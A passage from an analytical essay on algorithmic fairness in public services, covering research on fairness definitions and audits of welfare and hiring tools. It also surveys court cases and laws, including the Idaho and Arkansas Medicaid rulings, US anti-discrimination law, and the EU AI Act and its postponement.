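A public search engine would have no advertisers, but someone would still have to rank the pages. Noble would give that task to trained librarians, despite the biases in their own catalogues. The search engine would also need steady funding to keep up with the web. It would need strong protection from ministers who wanted to influence its results, because a new government can reverse the last one's policies. As the Pulitzer Center notes, the Trump administration rescinded its predecessor's plan for an AI Bill of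 Rights and dropped considerations of equity from national technology policy.

Regulation could start with a smaller step, record-keeping. Kleinberg and colleagues want developers to keep records that investigators can test. A similar rule could require search engines to store dated samples of their rankings so that researchers could check cases like Dylann Roof's search. The archive would show how often demeaning results appear and how long they last, though it would not correct them.

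## How did the two books change research on AI fairness?

When the two books came out in early 2018, computer scientists had been working on fairness for years, mostly by trying to define it mathematically. According to Saxena, Jung and colleagues in *AI Mismatches* (2025), machine learning researchers and legal scholars dominated the field at first, and much of their work consisted of writing formal definitions and adjusting data or models to meet them. Researchers have since paid more attention to the institutions that use the software, the way it depicts people, the views of those it affects, and tests by outsiders. Eubanks or Noble had written about each of these. But other people were pushing for the same changes, some of them earlier, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the books caused the shift.

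### Fairness as a formula

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. In many of the papers that followed, academics tried to work out whether ProPublica or the developer had the right test of fairness.

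In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) count dozens of definitions of fairness and describe some of the most common. Statistical parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires it to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. Families in danger must be equally likely to be flagged whichever group they belong to, and the same must be true among safe families.

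These two definitions conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning that what the model predicts is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose a county scores 1,000 families in each of two groups. In each group, its model flags 80 percent of the families in danger and 10 percent of the safe families.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families in danger | 200 | 100 |
| In danger and flagged | 160 | 80 |
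| Safe but flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of all families flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 53% |

The model satisfies equalised odds but not statistical parity. The county could reach parity by flagging 70 more families in group B. At best, these would include all 20 endangered families the model had missed, plus 50 safe ones. The model would then wrongly flag 15.6 percent of safe families in group B but still 10 percent in group A, so it would no longer satisfy equalised odds.

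This is not a quirk of the numbers. If *b* is a group's base rate, *t* the share of endangered families the model flags and *f* the share of safe ones, the share flagged overall is:

b × t + (1 − b) × f

When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap in flagging is the difference in base rates times (*t* − *f*), here 0.10 × 0.70, or 7 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*, which would make the model useless.

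In the last row of the table, a flag is wrong much more often in group B, although safe families in the two groups are equally likely to get one. The COMPAS dispute involved the same two kinds of measure. ProPublica looked at how often the score was wrong about people who didn't reoffend, and the company looked at how often a high score was right. In 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova, who later studied Allegheny County's tool, and a team including Jon Kleinberg separately proved that an imperfect score generally can't be equal across groups on both measures when base rates differ.

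The formulas have had practical uses. Bandy describes how LinkedIn applied such formulas to the search tool it sells to recruiters. In a test, the share of searches whose results reflected the gender mix of the candidates rose from about half to 95 percent, and the company adopted the new ranking worldwide.

But a formula depends on many assumptions. In the example, someone has already decided which families count as "in danger", perhaps from the records of an agency that watches group A more closely. The table also doesn't show what happens to a flagged family or whether the county should be scoring families at all, which are the questions Eubanks asked.

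### From the model to the institution

Programmers manage complexity by abstraction, treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit makes technical work on fairness ineffective and sometimes dangerously misguided. They describe five traps. Researchers may leave out the people and institutions around a model (framing), assume a tool built for one place will suit another (portability), or expect a formula to capture everything people mean by fairness (formalism). They may also overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people already there (ripple effect), or fail to consider that the best answer might not involve technology (solutionism).

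Indiana's welfare system illustrates the problem of framing, because a study of the software alone would miss most of the damage, which came from the call centres and the loss of caseworkers.

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, give another example of the framing trap. The ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80 percent confidence, while the company recommended 99 percent for police work. The ACLU answered that police would probably use 80 percent because it was the default setting. Whether the software was accurate enough therefore depended on the confidence threshold its users chose.

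In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) makes the more political criticism that fairness research has copied three weaknesses of American anti-discrimination law: it looks for individual bad actors, it treats race and gender as separate problems, and it concentrates on a narrow set of goods. Noble's book differs on all three points. Her argument doesn't depend on racist intent at Google, she writes about Black women in particular, and her main subject is how search results depict people, not who gets a job or a loan.

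However, the credit for this shift belongs to earlier scholarship rather than to the two books. Selbst and colleagues drew mainly on science and technology studies, whose scholars had spent decades examining how machines and institutions shape each other. The criticism that law treats race and gender separately comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who made it in 1989, and Noble works in the same Black feminist tradition. Eubanks contributed detailed cases, which this literature needed. Her account of a hospital patient who lost her Medicaid because she missed an appointment makes it easier to believe that a model's surroundings matter.

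Some researchers have since moved even further from the formulas. Saxena and colleagues examined 774 uses of AI, 261 of them harmful, and concluded that many failures were predictable before anyone wrote any code, because the task required more accuracy than the data could support. They complain that methods for removing bias are based on the assumption that a flawed system should be repaired, and don't address what developers should choose not to build. Their conclusion is close to that of Eubanks, though her objection is to rationing help rather than to attempting predictions that won't work.

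### Counting depiction as a harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues set out the distinction between allocative and representational harm in 2017, shortly before Noble's book came out. Most fairness research at the time was about loans, jobs and bail. Noble's 2013 article on the search for "black girls" provided one of the clearest examples of representational harm, and Bandy uses it as one.

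Later work made the categories more precise. In 2020 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers about "bias" in language software and found that the papers' reasons for concern were often vague. They asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom, and why. Noble's work on search does this, though it has other weaknesses. In 2023 Renee Shelby and colleagues expanded the two categories to five, adding worse service for some groups, damage to relations between people, and damage to society as a whole. They defined algorithmic harm by people's "adverse lived experiences" of a system in use, which also covers the administrative burden Eubanks describes.

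A definition this broad includes harms that are hard to measure consistently. Two researchers can check whether a model wrongly flags 10 or 15 percent of safe families and get the same answer, but they may disagree about how demeaning a page of search results is.

### Asking the people affected

A city can satisfy a sensible definition of fairness and still make life harder for the people it means to help. Cheng and colleagues describe a computer-generated plan for school starting times in Boston, designed to cut the cost of buses, improve racial equity and suit children's sleep patterns. It failed because its designers overlooked parents with children at several schools, who would have had to manage several timetables. Poorer parents, who often can't change their working hours, would have found this hardest.

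To find out which definition of fairness people prefer, Cheng and colleagues interviewed eight social work students, most with practical experience, and four parents. Each spent about 90 minutes exploring artificial data modelled on Allegheny County's. They compared invented families, looked at how the model's errors differed between groups, and explained their reasoning aloud.

Eight of the twelve participants wanted equalised odds. Statistical parity had support in 43 percent of answers, and leaving the characteristic out of the model had support in 42 percent. On race, the group split evenly over whether the model should include it. One participant thought including race would allow systemic racism, while another wanted it included so that the model could prioritise people of colour for help. Many would accept unequal error rates if equalising them meant more mistakes overall.

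These percentages come from only twelve people, so they are weak evidence of public opinion, and the researchers did not require the parents to have been investigated by an agency. The interviews are better evidence that people who understand the options still disagree. If so, consulting the public won't give a developer one correct formula.

Cheng and colleagues cite Eubanks's argument that poor families are at a disadvantage because agencies hold more data about them. They also asked participants how a model should treat families on public assistance, a question about class that studies of race and gender often omit. But their interviews were about how to make a model fair, whereas Eubanks had questioned whether the county should have one.

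A year later, four of the same researchers helped study her question for *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The team held seven online workshops with 35 people, including 14 parents with experience of child protection and about 20 people with training or jobs in the field. A mother whose child had gone into foster care told them, "Computers don't make decisions; people make decisions". Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current risk models would improve outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral.

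Some participants suggested using the data to judge the agency, since it had failed six times to help a family with six past cases. Others wanted a tool to tell teachers and doctors when a report is unnecessary, or thought that the money spent on models should go to families. Participants' opinions about the software didn't always match their opinions about the agency. Two would have abolished the child welfare system but kept the models, while a parent wanted to keep the system and abolish the models.

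Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use such models at all, but their sample is too narrow to support so general a conclusion. They recruited through personal contacts and a parents' organisation that trains advocates, which probably attracted critics. Only one participant had grown up in foster care and one had been adopted, so the study included almost none of the children the agency exists to protect, who might have wanted it to step in sooner.

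Because Stapleton and colleagues worked independently of any agency, participants could reject the whole idea. In earlier workshops that Anna Brown and colleagues ran with an agency, people also distrusted the system, but the researchers proposed more openness and better communication as the remedy. Stapleton and colleagues admit that their independence also means no agency has any reason to follow their advice.

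This study makes more use of Eubanks than the others do. It cites her among critics who think the models are still discriminatory and inaccurate, and it draws on the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who developed her own argument about surveillance in a long review of Eubanks's book.

Refusing a system has since become a research subject of its own. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) traced 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with the organisation abandoning the system. In Arkansas, a person receiving care at home asked the state to switch off software that had cut their hours of help, and getting it switched off took three years and a court ruling. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate for such campaigns in general.

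Other researchers have kept working with agencies but stopped trying to predict harm. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested whether language models could track families' progress using the notes of a large Canadian child welfare agency, which worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long. The models could help track whether a family was meeting its agreed goals, but they failed on cases that required a social worker's judgement, where staff most wanted help.

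### Audits before and after Noble

Outside audits began long before either book. Vecchione and colleagues trace them to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to survey racial discrimination. In the 1970s the federal housing department paid for large studies in which Black and white testers tried to rent or buy the same homes. Later researchers mostly sent matched job applications by post or online. This was cheaper and easier to control, but it no longer involved the communities concerned and covered only one step of a longer process. Of more than 100 such studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer.

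Vecchione and colleagues want people who audit algorithms to return to the older practice. Eubanks had worked in a similar way, starting with community organisations and following families through a whole system, though she described cases and did not run experiments.

Noble has a firmer place in this history. Bandy calls her 2013 article one of the earliest and most important audits of discrimination in search. Of the 62 audits he found, only one, a 2012 study of online prices, was older. The only other search audit from 2013 measured how much Google personalised its results. The number of audits rose from eight in 2017 to 14 in 2018 and 22 in 2019.

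That growth began too early to be mainly an effect of the books, since a study published in 2018 had often started the year before. Bandy's method also suggests that the books were not the main cause. Besides searching for keywords, he looked for papers that cited any of three works, which he chose because audits so often cited them as motivation. These were by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, Tarleton Gillespie and Rob Kitchin, and none was by Noble or Eubanks, although Noble's article was older than all three.

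Another study from February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades*, probably did more to shape how researchers test software. It measured how well commercial programs could tell a person's gender from a photograph. One program, Face++, misclassified 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men and 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women. Like Noble, Buolamwini and Gebru showed that Black women can fare worse than one would expect from looking at race or gender alone. But they used a fixed set of faces and a simple error rate, which made their test much easier to repeat than Noble's close reading. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated it in 2019 to see whether the companies had improved, and researchers in India adapted it for Indian faces and voices.

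### Cited, but how closely read?

Scholars can cite a book without using its argument, and Bandy's review contains two small examples. It lists "digital poorhouse" among scholars' terms for racially discriminatory algorithms, although Eubanks coined it to describe how agencies manage poor people of every race. Bandy's text explains that Noble studied race and gender together, but his table of audits lists her article under race alone, a simplification she had already objected to.

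The sociologist Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) makes the influence of either book still harder to isolate. Benjamin's phrase "the New Jim Code", a reference to the Jim Crow segregation laws, describes technology that reproduces racial inequality while appearing more objective than what it replaced. Researchers often cite Benjamin, Noble and Eubanks together for the general point that technology can deepen inequality. Such a citation suggests that the books are well regarded, but the researchers might have written the same paper without them.

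A study published in 2022, four years after Eubanks's and Noble's books, suggests that much of the field had not adopted their approach of starting from named people or groups and a particular system. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read four years of papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. They recorded whether each paper dealt with a concrete use or with people's actual experience, and whether it named the groups at risk. They judged that most papers had commendable aims but gave only shallow attention to the effects on marginalised people.

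### Two audits published in 2026

The new approach is clearest in audits that follow people through a whole institution. *Applied and Filtered*, by Galdón-Clavell (2026), covers Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Its staff use a commercial program called TalentClue to search for candidates, then send shortlists to employers. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing company Eticas, analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

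Gaps between men and women appeared once she separated the agency's jobs by pay and hours. Across all jobs, women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.5% | 9.4% | 101% |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 79% |
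| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 83% |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 103% |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 76% |

Two of these ratios fall below the American four-fifths guideline. Women also matched with lower-paid vacancies than men did in 15 of 20 sectors. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the records.

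Galdón-Clavell can't say what caused the gaps. She had no information on candidates' skills or experience, the agency kept no record of its staff's search terms, and the software company did not disclose how TalentClue ranks people. The overall gap between men and women in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while shortlisting became about half as common for everyone. She therefore argues that agencies should monitor fairness continuously, which is sensible but would also benefit a company that sells audits.

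The second audit, of a child welfare model in Latin America, is older. Eticas delivered its report to the government in March 2020, but nobody released it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings without naming the country. The model scored 3.9 million children each month, using 280 pieces of information about them and their families. Local offices received alerts about the 5 percent with the highest scores.

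The score predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family, but officials presented it as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers had tried five possible proxies and kept programme entry because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to the harm.

The model's advertised accuracy was also misleading. Given one child who was later separated and one who was not, it ranked the separated child higher 94 percent of the time, but at the threshold staff used, it flagged only 73 percent of the separated children. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated. If those figures held across the country, the model would flag 5,000 of every 100,000 children, including 219 of the 300 who would be separated. More than 95 percent of the flagged children would stay at home, though some of them might still need help.

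Indigenous children got higher scores than others, although the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Foreign children got lower scores than citizens, perhaps because many had no national identity number and so left fewer records. The model used 40 facts about mothers and 15 about fathers. Scores rose as parents' education and their municipality's income fell, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the model a detector of poverty. As in Allegheny County, the link to poverty alone doesn't prove the scores wrong. Scoring 16- and 17-year-olds was more clearly a mistake, because the developers had excluded them from the training data.

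Eubanks's chapter on Allegheny County describes many of the same problems: a proxy used in place of harm, extensive records on the poor, and a family history that carries over to the children. Yet neither 2026 paper cites Eubanks or Noble. The Barcelona audit credits Selbst and colleagues and Gender Shades instead. That is a reason not to overstate the books' direct influence on auditors, but it strengthens Eubanks's argument, because people with access to another country's data found the same problems without relying on her account.

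Eticas recommended that the government tell staff what the score really predicts and how many children it misses. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume that the model is still in use, but they don't know whether anyone followed the advice because the report stayed secret.

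## What protection do laws and official rules now give?

A judge can order a government to stop using an automated system, whereas an auditor can only advise it to. To get such an order, someone harmed by an automated decision has to bring a claim that courts recognise.

| Claim | What the person has to show | What they can usually win |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | The state took away something the law entitled them to, without proper notice, reasons or a hearing | A new decision or a fairer appeal |
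| Faulty rule-making | The agency adopted the system without the public notice the law requires | A halt until the agency adopts it properly |
| Disparate impact | The system harms a legally protected group more than others, without a good enough reason | A change of practice, sometimes money |
| Data protection | An organisation misused their data, or let software alone make an important decision | Access, correction or human review, sometimes money |

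Claims about due process or rule-making can succeed without any evidence that the software is biased.

### Idaho's budget tool

The US Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that welfare recipients must get a hearing before the state cuts them off. Since 1976, judges deciding how much procedure someone is due have weighed what the person could lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government. In Indiana, *Perdue v. Gargano* was about the wording of notices, while the court in Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* went further and examined the state's formula.

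The case covered about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who received Medicaid care at home instead of in an institution. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how software set a yearly budget for each of them. The software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer on an assessment form. One woman's budget began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and adjusted the total for her other answers in the same way. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

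Idaho had built the tool from past records, many of them faulty. The state began with 3,512 records and used 733, or 21 percent. (The ruling's figure of 66 percent unused is right only if one excludes the first 1,300 that staff discarded.) One record listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The state argued that 733 records were enough for the statistics, but Judge B. Lynn Winmill thought that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

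State staff estimated, but had never checked, that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little, or 360 to 540 people. A manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began. Staff had once reviewed disputed budgets by hand and raised 62 percent of them, but the state had abolished those reviews. The tool was probably wrong in less than 62 percent of all cases, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review.

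Appeals were a poor substitute. A participant could get more money only if "health and safety" required it, a phrase the state had never defined, and managers gave no reasons when they refused. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help with an appeal. Much of the assessment came from a copyrighted booklet, which the state would not let participants submit as evidence at their hearings.

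Winmill ruled that the state had unfairly threatened participants' benefits, because both the unreliable tool and the appeals process violated due process. He told the state to plan how it would define the standard, find every participant a competent helper, make the scoring pages available, and repair and regularly test the tool. But he rejected the claim that the programme openly discriminated against these participants, because the law set similar budget limits for other disabled people.

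The lawsuit gave the plaintiffs real protection, because an injunction restored their budgets to the level before the July 2011 cuts. Replacing the tool has taken much longer. According to the ACLU of Idaho's page *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, said in November 2025 that the state had still not introduced a fair system.

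### A short victory in Arkansas

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas had decided how many hours of home care physically disabled people on Medicaid received, up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm that sorted people into 23 tiers by their answers to 286 questions, and nurses could no longer change the result. The weekly hours of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 to 32. Louella Jones's fell from 40 to 19, and she testified that she had gone without food and sat in soiled clothing.

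By May 2016 the change had cut hours for 47 percent of recipients and raised them for 43 percent, according to figures the plaintiffs cited in the state Supreme Court case *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017). The plaintiffs argued that the cuts had hit the most disabled people hardest.

The court did not decide whether that was true. It upheld a temporary order for the seven plaintiffs because the agency had probably broken the state's rule-making law. The official notice had not mentioned the algorithm, and a letter had told recipients that only the programme's name was changing. In May 2018 a lower court barred the method for everyone until the agency adopted it properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

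Arkansas couldn't simply go back to relying on nurses' judgment, because the federal Medicaid agency said it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. The state issued an emergency rule, which Chief Justice Dan Kemp thought had "circumvented" the court's order. He was in the minority when the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned a contempt ruling against the state's Department of Human Services, according to the same paper's *Justices overturn contempt-of-court order*. By April 2019 the department had adopted a new rule and the lower court had lifted its ban, so the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The rule-making law had only required Arkansas to announce the change properly, not to show that the algorithm was accurate.

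Due process protects a benefit only if a person is entitled to it, and people in Los Angeles are not entitled to subsidised housing. Parents in Allegheny County get a court hearing if the county wants to take their child into care, but they get no hearing before an investigator visits.

### Does access to the evidence help?

The Idaho plaintiffs could attack the formula because their lawyers had obtained the state's data and questioned its analysts under oath. Stewart's study of legal disputes linked such access to winning, and Stewart argues that access matters more than an explanation. Among challengers who had evidence, 94 percent succeeded both when the organisation had explained its decision in detail and when it had explained nothing. The four challengers who got a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

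These figures don't give a claimant's odds of success, because lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, claimants drop cases when the records show nothing wrong, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong. One person classified all 168 cases, and the paper's tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of finished cases without evidence. Some entries counted as successes are not legal challenges, including Amazon's decision to scrap its CV-screening tool and the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The list also includes a failed 2012 challenge to Indiana's welfare automation but omits *Perdue v. Gargano*, which claimants largely won that year.

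Stewart proposes a right to test a system before going to court. A person refused by a model could resubmit the case up to 50 times with different details to see what changed the result. In Idaho, a participant could have learned how much money depended on one disputed answer. For fraud models, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests, since cheats could otherwise learn to avoid detection.

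### Discrimination law and the poor

Intentional discrimination is hard to prove when software doesn't use race. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. Suppose a Black patient brought such a claim against the hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. She would first show that Black patients got lower scores than equally ill white patients. The hospital could reply that predicting costs served a legitimate purpose. She could still win by showing that another model, such as one that predicted illness, would serve that purpose about as well with a smaller racial gap.

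In practice, she might never get to make that argument. Title VI, the civil rights law for programmes that receive federal money, covers most hospitals and benefit agencies. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people can sue under it only for intentional discrimination, so they had to rely on federal agencies to act on disparate impact.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. People can still sue employers and landlords over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015. These changes therefore matter most for public services, where claimants depended on the government to enforce the rule.

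Discrimination law also mostly omits Eubanks's main subject, class. In *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court declined to give poor people the strong constitutional protection that applies to race. Britain's Equality Act lists nine protected characteristics, but poverty is not one of them. Quebec, by contrast, bans discrimination based on "social condition". In most places, a family that proves a county gives poor people higher risk scores must also show harm connected with race, disability or another protected characteristic before it has proved anything unlawful.

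Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, managed to do this with a tenant-screening score. A landlord had refused her although a housing voucher would have paid most of her rent. She argued that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and also voucher holders, whom Massachusetts law protects. SafeRent, the company that provided the score, settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting fault.

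### Why search results rarely give anyone a claim

Search results that show pornography for "black girls" demean millions of people but usually give none of them grounds to sue. Defamation law protects identifiable people, not large groups. Discrimination law covers jobs, housing and services far more than it covers how companies depict people. In the United States, the First Amendment can protect a search engine's choice of results, as a federal court held in a 2014 case against the Chinese company Baidu. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also shields websites from most claims over material that other people posted.

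The daughter of Clementa Pinckney, the pastor Dylann Roof murdered in Charleston, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, arguing that Facebook's recommendations had helped to radicalise Roof. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred her main claims. Stewart presents her case and five other failed platform cases as proof that evidence is useless where the law grants immunity. But judges dismissed all six early, before plaintiffs normally get a company's internal records, so the plaintiffs probably did not have full access to the evidence. And the Supreme Court decided one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under a terrorism law, not Section 230.

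European law gives named people more help. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2013 that Google must remove defamatory autocomplete suggestions about a person once it knows of them. The nearest equivalent for groups is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. It also lets approved researchers request data, which could provide some of the evidence that Noble lacked.

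### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of software alone to make decisions that seriously affect people. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each score the software produces. In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder by ruling that a credit score itself counts as a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A government can still authorise automated decisions by law, provided the law includes safeguards. Britain relaxed its own version of the rule in 2025 for decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

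The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers must control the quality of their data and design the system so that people can oversee it. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* notes that authorities must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

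None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

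Authorities with older systems have even longer, until August 2030. Cooley's summary could suggest that all public authorities have until then, but the legal text, reproduced in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives that date in a paragraph about systems already in use. A city that introduces a benefits model in 2028 must therefore comply at once, while one that already has a model can wait until August 2030 unless it significantly changes the design.

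The Act may also fail to cover some of the worst failures. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so Robodebt's income averaging would probably not count as AI.

The July amendment does remove one obstacle to finding bias, by letting more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for it when strictly necessary. It cites eligibility and risk-scoring tools as a reason for this change. Missing data blocked such a test of the advances model in Britain, which is outside the EU.

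### What reached officials

Philip Alston, then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, raised concerns much like Eubanks's at the General Assembly in October 2019. His report, *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston 2019), describes a "digital welfare state" that already existed or was emerging in many countries. He warned that governments were using technology to "surveil, target, harass and punish" poor people, as quoted in the O'Neill Institute's *Privatization of Public Services and the Risks to Human Rights*. He may have reached these concerns independently of Eubanks, since he had visited Britain and the United States and received 60 submissions from 34 countries. His report was not binding on governments, but he also submitted a brief to the Dutch court that later struck down SyRI.

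The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) cited Noble's book and listed sexualised results for searches such as "Black girls" as an example of discrimination, though the example was already out of date. The blueprint created no enforceable rights, and the next administration rescinded it.

The judges in Idaho and Arkansas can't have relied on either book, because they issued their main rulings in 2016 and 2017.

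### Washington's rules and its databases

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that largely determine access to benefits. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, assess their effects on civil rights and offer people a human review or appeal. The guidance dropped earlier duties to reduce discrimination between groups and to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. It applies to federal agencies, but states and counties ran the systems in Indiana, Idaho, Arkansas and Allegheny County.

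The federal government is also linking more records. A March 2025 executive order directed agencies to share data with one another and to obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money. The agriculture department then demanded that states hand over personal details of food stamp recipients. A group of states sued, and in October 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the department from withholding money from those states for refusing.

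Supporters of linking want to extend it. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, argues that it should cover both permanent programmes and temporary ones created in recessions. He cites the Labor Department's estimate that 36 percent of payments in a pandemic unemployment programme were improper. That is a serious failure, although improper payments include honest mistakes as well as fraud.

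The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 gives Americans some protection against bad data matches. An agency generally can't cut someone's benefits because two databases disagree until it has checked the information independently and given the person notice and time to object. Robodebt had no such safeguard in most cases. But the American law covers only matches that involve federal records, so it would not have stopped Michigan's MiDAS from comparing claims with wage reports the state already held.
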